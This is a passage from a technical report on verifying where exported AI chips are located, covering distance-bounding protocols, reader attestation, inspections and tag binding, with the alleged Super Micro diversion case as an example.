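In Brands and Chaum's basic version, the tag generates n random answer bits beforehand, one for each round. After the rounds, it signs or otherwise authenticates both the challenges it received and the answers it sent. To get the answers early, an attacker's device near the reader must send guessed challenges to the distant tag before the reader reveals the real ones. If any guess is wrong, the tag authenticates the wrong challenges and the verifier rejects the result. The chance that all the guesses are right is (1/2)ⁿ, or about one in a million for 20 rounds.

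This version does not stop a dishonest tag from sending its answers before the challenges arrive. In another version, the tag first commits to a secret string of bits, M, which it cannot change later. It then answers each challenge bit with 0 if that bit equals the matching bit of M and 1 if it differs (an exclusive OR), so the tag cannot know the right answer until the challenge arrives.

Hancke and Kuhn designed a simpler protocol for tags with very little power:

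1. The reader sends a nonce. The tag and the reader each use it with their shared key to calculate two lists of n bits.
2. The reader waits a fixed time for the tag to finish. It does not count this time towards the distance.
3. In each timed round, the reader sends a random bit. If it is 0, the tag returns the next bit from the first list. If it is 1, the tag returns the next bit from the second list. The tag deletes the bit it did not use.
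4. The reader accepts the tag if the answers are right and arrive in time.

If the lists begin 1001 and 0111, and the reader sends 0, 1, 0, 0, the tag returns 1, 1, 0, 1. It only has to look up each bit, which takes far less time than encryption.

An attacker can again guess the challenges and collect the distant tag's answers in advance. Each guess is right half the time, which gives the attacker the correct bit. When the guess is wrong, the tag has deleted the bit the attacker needs, but a random answer is still right half the time. The attacker therefore succeeds in each round with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and in all n rounds with probability (3/4)ⁿ. Getting this below one in a million takes 49 rounds, compared with 20 for Brands and Chaum's protocol.

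Radio noise makes more rounds necessary. If the verifier rejected a tag for a single wrong bit, it would reject many honest tags, so Hancke and Kuhn let it accept any tag with at least k correct answers out of n. The probability that an attacker passes is then

Σ C(n, i) × (3/4)ⁱ × (1/4)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i rounds from n. Suppose noise corrupts 5% of the answers. With 100 rounds and a threshold of 90, the attacker passes about once in 7,300 attempts, but an honest tag fails 1.1% of the time. With 200 rounds and a threshold of 175, the attacker passes about once in 107,000 attempts, and an honest tag fails about once in 111,000. A site that read 1,250 server tags every hour would have a false alarm roughly every four days. An attacker would cause thousands of failures before a success, which the verifier should notice.

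The radio link also has to send each bit quickly. Clulow, Hancke and colleagues (2006), in *So Near and Yet So Far*, found that avoidable delays in the communication channel weaken distance bounding even if the protocol is sound. They also broke several published protocols in which a dishonest device could guess some of its answers and send them early. A reader therefore has to time individual bits in the radio hardware rather than run the protocol over an ordinary data connection.

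### Ultra-wideband ranging

The bandwidth of a radio signal limits how precisely a receiver can time it. Hancke and Kuhn estimate the distance resolution as c/B, where c is the speed of light and B is the bandwidth. An ordinary ISO/IEC 14443 link has a bandwidth of about 300 kHz, which gives a resolution of about 1 km. Hancke and Kuhn considered this inadequate, as it would be for a door lock, but it is enough to distinguish a location in Johor from one in Shenzhen.

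Ultra-wideband (UWB) radio measures distance more precisely by sending very short pulses over a wide range of frequencies. A bandwidth of 500 MHz gives a resolution of about 60 cm by the same estimate, and signal processing can improve on that. Phones, tracking tags and car keys use UWB to measure distances to within roughly 10 cm.

UWB ranging has its own weaknesses. In *Ghost Peak* (2022), Leu, Camurati and colleagues attacked the UWB chips in iPhones and AirTags with a device that cost about $65. Without knowing the secret keys, they made devices 12 m apart appear to be touching in up to 4% of attempts. A 12 m error is enough to unlock a car but hardly matters for export control. Still, the attack shows that a distance measurement can be insecure even when its cryptography is secure, if the receiver can mistake interference for an early signal.

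Power is a bigger obstacle for tags. A commercial UWB radio typically needs tens of milliwatts or more while receiving, thousands of times the 10 microwatts available to the passive UHF tag in the earlier example. Hancke and Kuhn tried to avoid this by putting nearly all the complicated circuits in the reader, but as of 2005 they had not demonstrated a working version of their design. A tag with a battery or power from the server could use an ordinary UWB chip, but the verifier could no longer read a server-powered tag while the server was boxed.

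### When the owner controls the tag

Hancke and Kuhn assume that the tag does not cooperate with a device closer to the reader. Researchers call such cooperation terrorist fraud. The distant tag could give the nearby device both its lists of bits before the timed rounds began, and the device would then answer every challenge correctly and on time.

Some protocols try to deter this kind of help. In *Distance-Bounding Proof of Knowledge Protocols to Avoid Terrorist Fraud Attacks* (2004), Bussard and Bagga design the answers so that anyone who has both possible answers for every round can work out the tag's permanent key. A cardholder might help a stranger once but would not want to hand over the card's key for good.

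This deterrent would not work in a data centre, because the same company would own the distant tag and the nearby device and would have no reason to withhold the key from the device. New protocols also bring new risks. Peris-Lopez and colleagues examined one designed to be secure and private while needing little computation, and found that an eavesdropper could recover the tag's permanent key.

The verifier therefore has to make sure that the owner cannot extract the key or change how the tag behaves. As long as the tag follows its protocol, it never reveals both lists, so the owner can only attempt an ordinary relay, which distance bounding can detect. If the owner has the key, a copy of the tag beside the reader passes every test, and the verifier cannot even be sure that a genuine tag answered.

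The measurement also proves the tag's distance only to whoever made it. Hancke and Kuhn state that their protocol does not prove the distance to a third party who distrusts the reader. Someone who controls the reader could report a 120-nanosecond round trip to a regulator in Washington without measuring anything.

### Colluding devices and position proofs

Several readers can narrow down the position of a single tag, because each reader places it within a sphere around itself and the tag must be where the spheres overlap. But *Position Based Cryptography* (Chandran, Goyal, Moriarty and Ostrovsky, 2009) proved that timing alone cannot verify a position when several devices cooperate to fake it.

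Suppose two verifiers are at opposite ends of a 300 km line, and a device claims to be in the middle. The verifiers time their messages to reach the middle at the same moment. A device that is really there combines the two messages and replies. The message from the left takes 0.5 milliseconds to reach the middle, and the reply takes another 0.5 milliseconds to reach the verifier on the right, for a total of 1 millisecond.

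Now suppose nobody is in the middle, but two cooperating devices are at 100 km and 200 km. The device at 200 km already has the message from the right when the message from the left arrives after 0.67 milliseconds. It calculates the answer and sends it the remaining 100 km to the verifier on the right. This takes 0.33 milliseconds, so the correct reply arrives after exactly 1 millisecond. The device at 100 km does the same for the verifier on the left. Adding more verifiers does not help, because the attackers can add more devices.

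The proof relies on three assumptions:

- The honest device has no secret that the attackers lack, so only its position sets it apart.
- The attackers can put devices anywhere except the claimed position, and these can communicate at the speed of light.
- The devices can store and copy every message they receive.

Chandran and his co-authors showed that secure positioning becomes possible without the last assumption, if the verifiers send bursts of data too large for the attackers to store in full. This is hard to arrange in practice. A tag with a well-protected key avoids the first assumption instead, because the cooperating devices cannot calculate its answers, so the theorem does not apply to it. But if the owner has copied the key, the theorem applies again, and more readers and better clocks will not restore the proof of location.

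### A rack moved together with its beacon

A tag reading can also mislead the verifier about location even when the tag really is near the reader. Suppose an owner in Gdansk has a rack of 32 GPUs, with a tag on each server and a reader bolted inside the rack. The owner takes the whole rack to Kaliningrad by lorry and connects it to the internet there.

If the servers, tags and reader are moved together, every tag is still genuine, answers fresh challenges and is half a metre from the reader. Distance bounding gives the same result as before, to the nanosecond. If the servers listen for a beacon in the rack, they still detect it, because it has moved with them. Nobody has attacked the radio link. Hancke and Kuhn say in the slides presenting their protocol that distance bounding limits how far apart two devices are but does not give an absolute location.

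The position of the reader affects how easily an owner can move GPUs unnoticed. Suppose one UHF reader, fixed to the building, serves four racks. If the owner removes one rack and leaves the reader, the next reading shows that 32 GPUs are missing. If the owner takes the reader too, the 96 GPUs in the other three racks can no longer be read. Readers should therefore be outside the racks and shared between them. This makes it harder to move part of a site unnoticed, but the owner could still move all four racks with their reader.

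Moving a rack also interrupts the readings. Dismantling, transporting and reconnecting it would probably take at least several hours, so a verifier that checks every hour would notice the gap. But power cuts and planned maintenance also cause gaps, so a gap is only a reason to investigate. To learn where the rack is now, the verifier needs evidence from outside the rack, such as an inspector's visit, a reader that can prove its own position or a measurement of network delay.

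### Neighbouring systems that check one another

Another proposal needs no fixed beacons. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Mark Tehranipoor, a professor at the University of Florida and co-founder of the security company Caspia Technologies, describes systems that regularly ping their neighbours. If somebody removes one system, the others detect its absence. To avoid detection, an owner would have to move the whole group of systems.

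Tehranipoor says of the chips in his proposal, "you don't know exactly where they are, but you know they're together." As with the moved rack, an owner could move the whole group without being detected. This is harder at a larger scale, since an owner who wants to divert eight GPUs might have to move thousands. The proposal also avoids the main practical objection to tags, which is that they need a reader at each site.

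How much the cost rises depends on how many absences the verifier tolerates. Servers break, and owners replace them. If the verifier ignored absences of up to 5% at a site with 1,250 servers, the owner could remove 62 servers without raising an alarm. At eight GPUs per server and $30,000 per GPU, the missing GPUs would be worth almost $15 million. The verifier could instead ask for an explanation of every missing server, but it would then have to investigate ordinary repairs.

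The proposal also assumes that the neighbouring systems are first set up in the right place. In the smuggling pattern that Grunewald describes, the shell company may send the chips on to China without ever installing them. The systems would then form their neighbourhood in China and correctly report that they were all together. Smugglers already move whole shipments of up to 10,000 GPUs at once.

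The pings also need protection against relays. Semiconductor Engineering gives no time limit for them and no test results. Without a limit, a system moved to Shenzhen could keep answering pings over the internet from the systems it used to sit near in Johor. The systems would need keys and timed exchanges, as tags and readers do.

Mutual checks would be more useful if the verifier could confirm one system's position by other means. Suppose an inspector has just visited one server, and each server can prove that it is within 15 m of the next. A server ten links along the chain is then at most 150 m from the one the inspector visited. The verifier would need to locate only a few systems at each site, provided none of the keys in the chain had been copied.

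## How a verifier could trust the readers and beacons

A tag reading shows at most that a tag was near a reader, so the verifier has to trust the reader. But the reader is in a building that belongs to the owner of the chips. A smuggler who owned the chips would therefore control physical access to the reader, its electricity and its network connection.

Such an owner could replace the reader with an ordinary computer that sends invented readings, or change the reader's software so that it hides missing tags. The owner could also move an unaltered reader to another country, or connect its antenna to something other than the racks. Attestation protects well against fake readers and altered software, but does very little against a genuine reader in the wrong place.

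### The roles in attestation

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, names the roles in an attestation system. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, published it in 2023. A tag system could fill the roles as follows.

| Role | Who could fill it | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | The reader | Produces signed evidence about itself |
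| Endorser | The reader's maker | Vouches for the reader's key and hardware |
| Reference value provider | Usually also the maker | Publishes the values that approved software should produce |
| Verifier | An independent auditor | Checks the evidence and issues a result |
| Relying party | BIS | Decides what to do about the result |

BIS could also check the evidence itself. If an auditor does this instead, BIS has to trust only the auditor's signature and does not have to keep track of every reader manufacturer's certificates and software versions.

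The site's owner should not be the endorser or the verifier. This could be a problem at large cloud companies, which increasingly make their own hardware. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry group that publishes standards for security chips, points out in *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) that collusion is less likely when the hardware vendor and the cloud operator are separate companies.

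### One reader, from the factory to a report

Suppose a UHF reader in Johor serves four racks, which hold 16 tagged servers with 128 GPUs. Its attestation could work like this:

1. At the factory, a security chip in the reader generates a private key and a matching public key. The private key never leaves the chip. The maker signs a certificate for the public key, which confirms that it belongs to a genuine reader.
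2. An auditor enters the public key in a register, together with the building and the four racks.
3. When the reader starts, code in its permanent memory calculates a hash of the next program before running it. A hash is a short value that changes if anyone alters the program. The next program does the same for the operating system, which does the same for the software that reads the tags.
4. The verifier sends a nonce. The reader passes it to the tags, collects their answers and signs them together with the nonce and the hashes.
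5. The verifier checks the signature and the certificate, makes sure that nobody has revoked the certificate, and compares the hashes with the reference values for approved software.
6. The verifier sends BIS a signed result. This could be a simple pass or a list of the servers whose tags answered.

The maker could also generate the key elsewhere and copy it into the reader, but it would then have to protect the key along the whole route. Encrypting the key on the way would require another secret key, which somebody would first have to deliver safely too. Birkholz and colleagues call this a recursive problem. Generating the key inside the reader avoids most of this problem, but the factory must still prevent anyone from swapping the public key before the maker certifies it. Otherwise an attacker could get a valid certificate for their own key.

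The hashes in step 3 describe the software at start-up. If an attacker breaks into the reader an hour later through a flaw in an approved program, the recorded hashes stay the same and the reader still passes.

The nonce has a similar limit. It proves that the reader signed the report after the verifier sent the nonce, but not when the reader collected the data. A compromised reader could sign last week's list of tags along with today's nonce, so the tags need to answer the nonce too, which only cryptographic tags can do.

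The register in step 2 is necessary because a certificate shows only that the maker produced the reader. Without the register, an owner could buy an identical reader, install it in Shenzhen and pass every other check. Birkholz and colleagues describe the same problem for a company that wants to admit its own laptops to its network, but not other healthy laptops from the same manufacturer.

Reference values are easier to use if every maker publishes them in the same format. A proposed format, the Concise Reference Integrity Manifest, was still a draft in early 2026, according to the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*.

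### Revoked keys and silent readers

If somebody copies a reader's private key, the verifier can revoke the certificate and reject all further reports signed with that key, but only after discovering the theft. Two readers using the same key at the same time would reveal it, so a careful owner would switch off the original.

A flaw in one model of reader could affect all 79 readers at the example site. If the maker revoked all their certificates, the verifier would lose track of 10,000 GPUs at once. Withdrawing the reference values for the faulty software would usually be better. The readers would then fail verification until the owner installed the corrected version, and the verifier could confirm the update from the new hashes.

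An owner who controls the network can delay or block a report but cannot change it without invalidating the signature. Birkholz and colleagues recommend that the relying party treat a device as non-compliant until it has a valid result for that device, so a reader whose report never arrived would fail the check.

The Trusted Computing Group warns that attestation has no effect on security if the verifier records results that nobody checks, and that a false failure can condemn equipment worth millions of dollars. BIS would therefore need a rule for how long a reader may be silent and what happens after that. A short limit would cause many needless investigations, while a long one would give the owner time to move the chips.

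### An owner with unlimited access

Attestation is easier when the device is on the verifier's own premises. Birkholz and colleagues observe that physical possession makes many attacks possible, so a company might trust a device in its own building but not one that belongs to somebody else. A tag reader at a suspect's data centre is in the suspect's possession, which supports IAPS's condition that tags would need more secure attestation of the equipment around them.

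Birkholz and colleagues describe several levels of protection for the private key. At the lowest level, the operating system keeps ordinary programs away from the key, which gives little protection against an owner who fully controls the operating system. A better design keeps the key in a restricted part of the device that only security software can use. The highest level uses special hardware to resist an attacker who opens the chip's casing, disturbs its power supply or clock, or works out the key from its power consumption.

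A reader probably needs the highest level to withstand a covert adversary. At $30,000 per GPU, the 128 GPUs in its four racks are worth $3.84 million. An owner who copied the reader's key could report all of them as present after selling them. Even if copying the key cost $100,000 in laboratory work, that would be less than 3% of the GPUs' value.

Each reader should also have its own key, so that the owner would have to repeat the attack for each group of four racks. If all readers of one model shared a key, a single successful attack could expose every site that used that model.

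### What the signature leaves open

None of the six steps depends on where the reader is. If the owner moves the reader from Johor to Shenzhen, its key, certificate and software stay the same, and so does the auditor's entry in the register.

The antenna connection is another weakness. In the Munich test data centre, each reader had four separate antennas. With this design, an owner could unscrew an antenna cable and connect it to a relay, or move the tags from the servers into a metal box and run the cable into the box. The reader's software would be unchanged, so the hashes would still match and the reader would sign its report as usual.

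Birkholz and colleagues require that the examined part of a device be unable to make the examining part report false results. A reader can meet this requirement for software by hashing a program before running it, but this method does not work for a cable or the contents of a rack.

One solution is to put the reader and its antenna in the same sealed case, although each rack would then need a separate device. Another is to give each antenna its own security chip. Birkholz and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for large network routers, in which each module produces its own evidence and a main module forwards it to the verifier. An antenna could use its chip's key to prove that it was still connected to the reader, but not that there was a rack in front of it.

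Beacons are harder to attest if they only transmit. A fixed number is as easy to copy from a beacon as from a tag. It would be more secure for the beacon to broadcast a new, unpredictable number every minute and for each server to include the latest one in its report. Even then, an owner could forward the number from Johor to Shenzhen in about 13 milliseconds, well before it changed. The beacon would therefore need a timed, two-way exchange with each server, like the one between a reader and a tag.

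### Location claims in existing standards

Several existing formats let a device include its location in an attestation report, but the location is only as reliable as its source.

The IETF defines one such format, the Entity Attestation Token, in RFC 9711. The token is a signed set of statements about a device. Its location field must contain latitude and longitude and can also contain altitude, estimated accuracy and the time of the measurement. The time matters because the device may report a saved position, perhaps hours after it last received a satellite signal.

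RFC 9711 sets no minimum level of security for the device or its statements. A reader could copy its coordinates from a file the owner wrote and still produce a valid token, so the verifier has to find out separately how the reader obtains its position.

Other fields in the token may be more useful to a verifier than the location. One counts how many times the device has started, and another gives the time since the last start. If an owner unplugs a reader to move it, the count will go up when it restarts, which gives the verifier a reason to ask questions. However, a battery could keep the reader running during the move. A third field reports whether anyone can use the device's debugging functions, which might give access to its memory. At the strictest of this field's five levels, not even the maker can turn those functions on again.

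*Trusted Geolocation in the Cloud* (IR 7904), published in 2015 by the American standards agency NIST, describes a prototype that includes a location label in a server's attestation. An administrator stores the label in the server's security chip, and management software runs a customer's programs only on servers with an acceptable label. The security chip protects the label against later changes, but the label is wrong if the administrator makes a mistake or somebody moves the server.

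The Trusted Computing Group suggests that a verifier can check whether a device is installed in the expected data centre. This works for a cloud company that checks its own machines, because the company knows where it installed them. In an export control case, the verifier would be relying on installation records supplied by the suspect.

More recent drafts combine attestation with evidence of location. *V-GAP* (Krishnan, 2026) proposes that a machine should receive credentials only if it runs approved software and is inside an approved area. A later version, *V-PEA* (Krishnan, 2026), explains that both checks are necessary because an unaltered machine may be outside the area and a compromised machine may falsely claim to be inside it. Both documents are individual drafts, which the IETF has not adopted, and *V-PEA* expires on 15 December 2026 unless it is renewed.

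In Krishnan's March draft, a machine called a Location Anchor Host provides the location evidence. A mobile phone operator, which the site owner does not control, can also endorse the location. But the operator would confirm the position of a mobile device, so the verifier would still have to know that this device was in or beside the reader. A proposal in slides from a July 2025 IETF meeting would tie a machine's certificate to approved satellite or mobile hardware. This would prevent the owner from replacing the receiver, but a genuine receiver can still pick up a false signal.

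### Where the chain of evidence can end

Suppose a verifier concludes that a GPU is in Johor because its tag is near a certain reader. It believes the reader is in Johor because the reader's satellite receiver reports coordinates there. Those coordinates are right for the reader if the receiver's antenna is on the roof of the same building, and a camera shows the antenna cable running to that roof. But the verifier then has to know where the camera is. Each device depends on another, and the owner controls all of them.

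This regress has to end with something the owner cannot easily arrange, which in practice means either a person who has visited the site or a physical limit such as the speed of light.

The table compares five methods for the example site, which has 10,000 GPUs in 313 racks and 79 UHF readers. Avellar and Grunewald describe inspections as costly and labour-intensive but give no price, so the table assumes $1,500 per inspector per day, including travel. The other site costs are also rough assumptions. The last column is a judgement based on the attacks described below.

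| Method | Cost | Accuracy | Strongest adversary it is likely to withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| An inspector installs and seals the readers | $15,000 once | The exact rack, at the time of installation | Covert, for as long as the seals are sound |
| Attested satellite receiver | $2,000 per site | About 3 m to 100 m, but for the antenna | Minimal |
| Network delay to the reader | $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a worldwide network | About 10 km to 1,000 km | Covert in many cases, if landmark servers are close |
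| Cameras with overlapping views | $96,000 per site, plus staff to review the video | The exact rack, if an inspector has placed the cameras | Covert, with other checks |
| Repeat visits | $12,000 a year | The exact rack, on the day of the visit | Covert, if the visits are unannounced |

None of these methods can stop an adversary that does not mind being discovered. A government, for example, can turn inspectors away or seize the whole data centre. The verifier would know that something was wrong, but it would not get the chips back.

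### Inspectors and seals

The installation cost is based on two inspectors spending half an hour on each reader, or about 40 hours in total. They check that each reader is genuine, bolt it to the building, and record which racks are in front of its antennas. They then seal the case, the bolts and the antenna connections.

An ordinary seal breaks when somebody removes it, but the verifier learns this only at the next visit. A case with electronic tamper detection can immediately erase the private key when somebody opens it, so the reader can no longer sign reports. To protect against movement as well, the sensors would have to detect when somebody removed the bolts, and they would need a battery in case the owner cut the power first. An accidental trigger would put the reader out of service until an inspector replaced it.

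Inspectors can be deceived too. In the alleged Super Micro scheme, the dummy servers carried the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers, and one defendant pretended to be an assistant from the site's local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that the company name its representatives in advance and that inspectors check credentials against that list on arrival. Inspectors should also test whether the equipment works. An inspector could test a tag reader by sending it a nonce from a portable device and checking the signature on the spot. This would expose a copy without the right key, but not a genuine reader with a tampered antenna.

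### Repeat visits

An inspection is good evidence only for the day it takes place, so inspectors need to return. The estimate of $12,000 a year assumes two visits, each by two inspectors for two days. Random dates keep the owner from knowing when to bring missing equipment back.

If random visits average two a year, the probability of no visit in t years is e^(−2t). Readers and servers that disappear for three months would go unnoticed about 61% of the time, and those that disappear for a year about 14% of the time. Random visits are therefore better at detecting permanent diversion than short absences. Averaging one visit a month would cut the three-month figure to about 5% but raise the cost to $72,000 a year per site.

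The verifier can also make the owner bring equipment to the inspector. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS select chips at random and require the owner to send them to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office within 24 to 48 hours. The short deadline makes it more likely that the chips were already in the country. They rate this method as highly effective, although embassies would need secure storage and trained staff.

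The same request could work for a reader, but the site would lose its readings from four racks while the reader was away. Near a border, the deadline would also be too long, because an owner could drive a reader about 100 km from Kaliningrad to Gdansk and still post it on time. Requesting the chips themselves is more direct and requires no reader.

### Satellite receivers and network delay

A satellite receiver is cheap, and a reader, unlike an AI chip, has room for several antennas. These help detect false signals that all come from one direction. Europe's Galileo satellites also let civilian receivers confirm that the navigation data are authentic. This makes a signal harder to forge, but it does not stop an attacker from forwarding a real one.

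For example, an owner could leave an antenna in Johor and send its signals to a reader in Shenzhen through optical fibre. The signals from all the satellites would arrive about 13 milliseconds late. Because the delay is the same for each, the receiver would still calculate the antenna's position in Johor, and only its clock would be wrong. The verifier could look for this error by comparing the clock with one it trusts, but over a network it would have to know how long the messages took to travel, so it would be measuring network delay anyway.

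Delay measurement works without a receiver. If a round trip between a landmark server in Gdansk and a reader takes 0.8 milliseconds, the one-way delay is 0.4 milliseconds. Light travels 200 km per millisecond in fibre, so the reader is at most 80 km away, which would rule out Kaliningrad.

The reader must answer quickly for this to work. If it took 1 millisecond to sign its answer and the verifier counted this as travel time, the distance limit would rise from 80 km to 180 km, and the reader could again be in Kaliningrad. The reader should therefore send a simple answer first and sign a record of the exchange afterwards, as in distance bounding.

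A radio link is faster than fibre, so a determined owner might beat the 200 km rule. The verifier could instead use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond. No owner can beat that limit, but many honest devices would fail to answer quickly enough to confirm their location. After trials with real network data, IAPS thought this might happen in more than half of cases. More landmark servers near high-risk borders would help but would make the network more expensive.

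Avellar and Grunewald estimate that a delay system would cost up to $1 million for software plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for servers, much more than IAPS's estimate of less than $1 million over several years. Tag readers compare better with delay measurement under this higher estimate. The $2.5 million a year for the cheapest server network would pay for inspectors to visit about 208 sites twice a year.

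But if the verifier needs this network to locate the readers, it could use the same network to locate the GPUs directly, because they already have keys and network connections. The tag system would then be useful mainly for identifying the building or rack and for checking GPUs that are switched off.

### Cameras that watch one another

Nuclear inspectors also need to know what happens at a site between visits. Avellar and Grunewald describe two precedents. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses cameras in tamper-indicating containers to monitor nuclear material. In Iraq, United Nations inspectors installed remote-controlled cameras at test stands for missile engines to confirm that nobody ran forbidden tests.

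For data centres, Avellar and Grunewald propose fixed cameras, each with a private key and an identity certificate, so that the auditor can confirm which camera a video comes from. Each camera must also be in view of at least one other, so that anyone who covers or moves it appears on video. The auditor controls the encrypted connection and can ask staff to perform unexpected actions, which makes it harder to substitute an old recording or an AI-generated one.

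Like a tag reader's certificate, a camera's certificate identifies the device but not the building it is in. If an owner built a matching room in another country and moved all the cameras there, their views would still overlap. The verifier therefore needs some other way to confirm where the cameras are. They are more useful after an inspection, when they can show that nobody has moved the readers, antennas or racks since the inspector left.

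The estimate of $96,000 assumes rows of 20 racks, with two cameras per row at $3,000 each. The owner could still switch off the electricity to all 32 cameras at once. Backup batteries would keep them recording, and the auditor could examine the video later even if the owner had also cut the network. Someone would also have to watch the video or check the alarms, which could cost more over several years than the cameras.

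Ordinary cameras may not be secure enough. Avellar and Grunewald would prefer cameras of IAEA quality, but these are not for sale. They suggest a commercial camera, the Axis Q6078-E, which has a security chip and digital certificates, but they could not confirm that it adds the time and location to its video.

Nuclear inspectors also have a system that combines cameras with laser scanners, which detect anything that crosses a boundary around guarded objects. An owner would have to deceive both the scanners and the cameras to remove a rack unnoticed. Avellar and Grunewald rate remote video inspection as moderately effective overall, and less effective than physical inspection.

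The IAEA concentrated its early inspections on declared facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Even good tag readers and cameras could have the same weakness, because they only monitor the sites that have them. They would miss chips that go straight from a shell company to an undeclared data centre.

### Combining the methods

Inspections, cameras and delay measurements are stronger together because they fail in different ways. An inspector can establish where the readers are, and cameras can show that they have stayed there. If the owner cuts the power to the cameras and takes everything to a distant country, the delay measurements should reveal the move. A move of only 50 km may not change the delay enough to detect, but the missing video gives the verifier a reason to send an inspector.

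The verifier could locate one reader by measuring its network delay and have the others prove that they are close to it, as with neighbouring servers. Readers have mains power, so they could use ultra-wideband radio for this. An inspector could seal the first reader into the building as an anchor, and only the anchor would need a fast connection to the landmark servers. An owner who copied the anchor's key could make the whole site appear to be somewhere else, so the anchor would be an obvious target. Two or three anchors per site would reduce this risk at little extra cost.

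### What secure attestation would require

The checklist below applies to a reader or beacon at a site whose owner may be a covert adversary.

| Requirement | Status | What is available or missing |
|---|---|---|
| A unique key generated inside the device, with a maker's certificate | Exists | Security chips can provide this, but a tag reader must include one |
| Hardware that resists key theft by the owner | Exists | It is available in specialised chips, but the whole reader needs independent testing |
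| Measured start-up and signed, fresh reports | Exists | RFC 9334 describes the process, and RFC 9711 provides a format for the reports |
| A common format for reference values | Draft | The IETF was still working on it in early 2026 |
| An attested antenna | Missing | Ordinary antennas have no key, and no signature shows what is in front of them |
| A location field in the report | Exists | The format does not require the location to be true |
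| Evidence that links the device's state to its location | Prototype | NIST used labels set by an administrator, and the newer IETF proposals are individual drafts |
| Delay measurement of the reader | Prototype | Developers have tested the principle on Nvidia's H100 GPU, but not on tag readers |
| Seals and cameras that record tampering between visits | Exists in nuclear safeguards | IAEA cameras are not on sale, and data centres have no equivalent standard |
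| A register of readers, keys and positions | Missing | BIS would have to create it or appoint somebody to do so |
| Accredited independent inspectors | Missing | BIS can carry out some inspections itself but has no accreditation system for auditors |
| A rule for failed or missing reports | Missing | BIS would have to set time limits and penalties |

Inspectors also need permission to enter the building. BIS could make access a condition of an export licence, but the owner might refuse entry once the chips had arrived. Avellar and Grunewald warn that checks on foreign companies may be impractical without formal cooperation between the United States and the governments concerned. The verifier would therefore need an agreement with Malaysia, for example, before relying on sealed readers in Johor.

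## Keeping a tag attached to the right chip

If someone has moved a tag away from its AI chip, a verifier may learn nothing about the chip by reading the tag, even if the tag is secure, the reader is trustworthy and the building's address is confirmed. The link between a tag and its chip is called binding. It can be physical, such as glue, solder or a seal, or cryptographic, such as a message that both devices sign. An owner who can break this link without leaving a trace can sell the chip while keeping the tag.

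### The replica servers in the Super Micro case

American prosecutors allege that smugglers did something similar with ordinary labels. On 19 March 2026 they unsealed an indictment of three men linked to Super Micro: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* summarises the charges. A company in Southeast Asia, which the indictment calls Company-1, allegedly bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 on the defendants' instructions. Prosecutors say a logistics firm then repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, including at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025.

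To hide the gap, the defendants allegedly placed thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working replicas, where Company-1 claimed to store the real ones. Some were in a rented warehouse for the manufacturer's audit in August 2025. The Department of Commerce planned its own inspection for December, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Before that inspection, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers on the boxes and dummies. Surveillance cameras filmed them doing it. The Department of Justice does not say whether the stickers came from the diverted servers or were copies.

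No trial has tested these details. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Fortune (2026) reports that his trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027. Sun has pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Hindustan Times' *The Other Nvidia Romance With an Executive at a Company* reports that Chang has not appeared in court. Supermicro is not a defendant, as the company notes in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026).

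### Removal, copying and substitution

An owner has three ways to produce a valid tag reading when the right chip is not present, and a defence against one may be useless against another.

| Attack | What the owner does | What helps | What does not help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Takes the tag off the chip and leaves it near the reader | A tag or seal that breaks when somebody detaches it | A secret key, because it moves with the tag |
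| Copying | Makes another device that gives the same answers | A well-protected secret key, or a physical feature that nobody can reproduce | Stronger glue |
| Substitution | Leaves the tag in place and replaces the chip behind it | A seal around the chip, a tag in the chip's own package, or a test of the chip itself | A secret key or stronger glue, because nobody touches the tag |

If the real servers in the Super Micro case had carried cryptographic tags beside their serial numbers, the smugglers could not have printed copies of the tags without the secret keys. But a hair dryer that loosens a sticker can probably loosen a tag with similar glue. Once moved to the dummies, the tags would still have answered every challenge correctly, and an inspector who trusted the answers might have skipped a more useful test, such as switching a server on.

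A tag inside each GPU's package would have made this much harder for the smugglers. With eight GPUs to a server, they would have needed 8,000 working tags to make a thousand convincing dummy servers, and they would have had to cut those tags out of GPUs they wanted to sell intact.

Simpler checks would also have exposed the dummies. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test the equipment and examine labels and stickers for tampering. If half the servers in a warehouse were dummies, a random sample of five would include at least one dummy about 97% of the time. Unpacking and starting five servers is much less work than tagging every server in advance.

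Tags have an advantage in a warehouse because an inspector can read a passive tag while the server is still in its box. The inspector could scan every box in a few hours and then power on a small sample of the servers. The scan would reveal missing tags, and powering on the sample would reveal dummies carrying tags taken from real chips.

The case also illustrates why the chipmaker or an independent body should record which tag belongs to which chip. The manufacturer's compliance staff put holds on some of the shipments, but Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to remove the holds, and Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor. If employees of a server maker issued the tags, a dishonest manager could register a spare tag for each server. Smugglers could then put the spares on dummies without having to remove any tags from the real servers.

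*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) also recommends neutral verification authorities. It examines threats from chip design through manufacturing and concludes that no single countermeasure gives enough protection.

### Inventory tags as security devices

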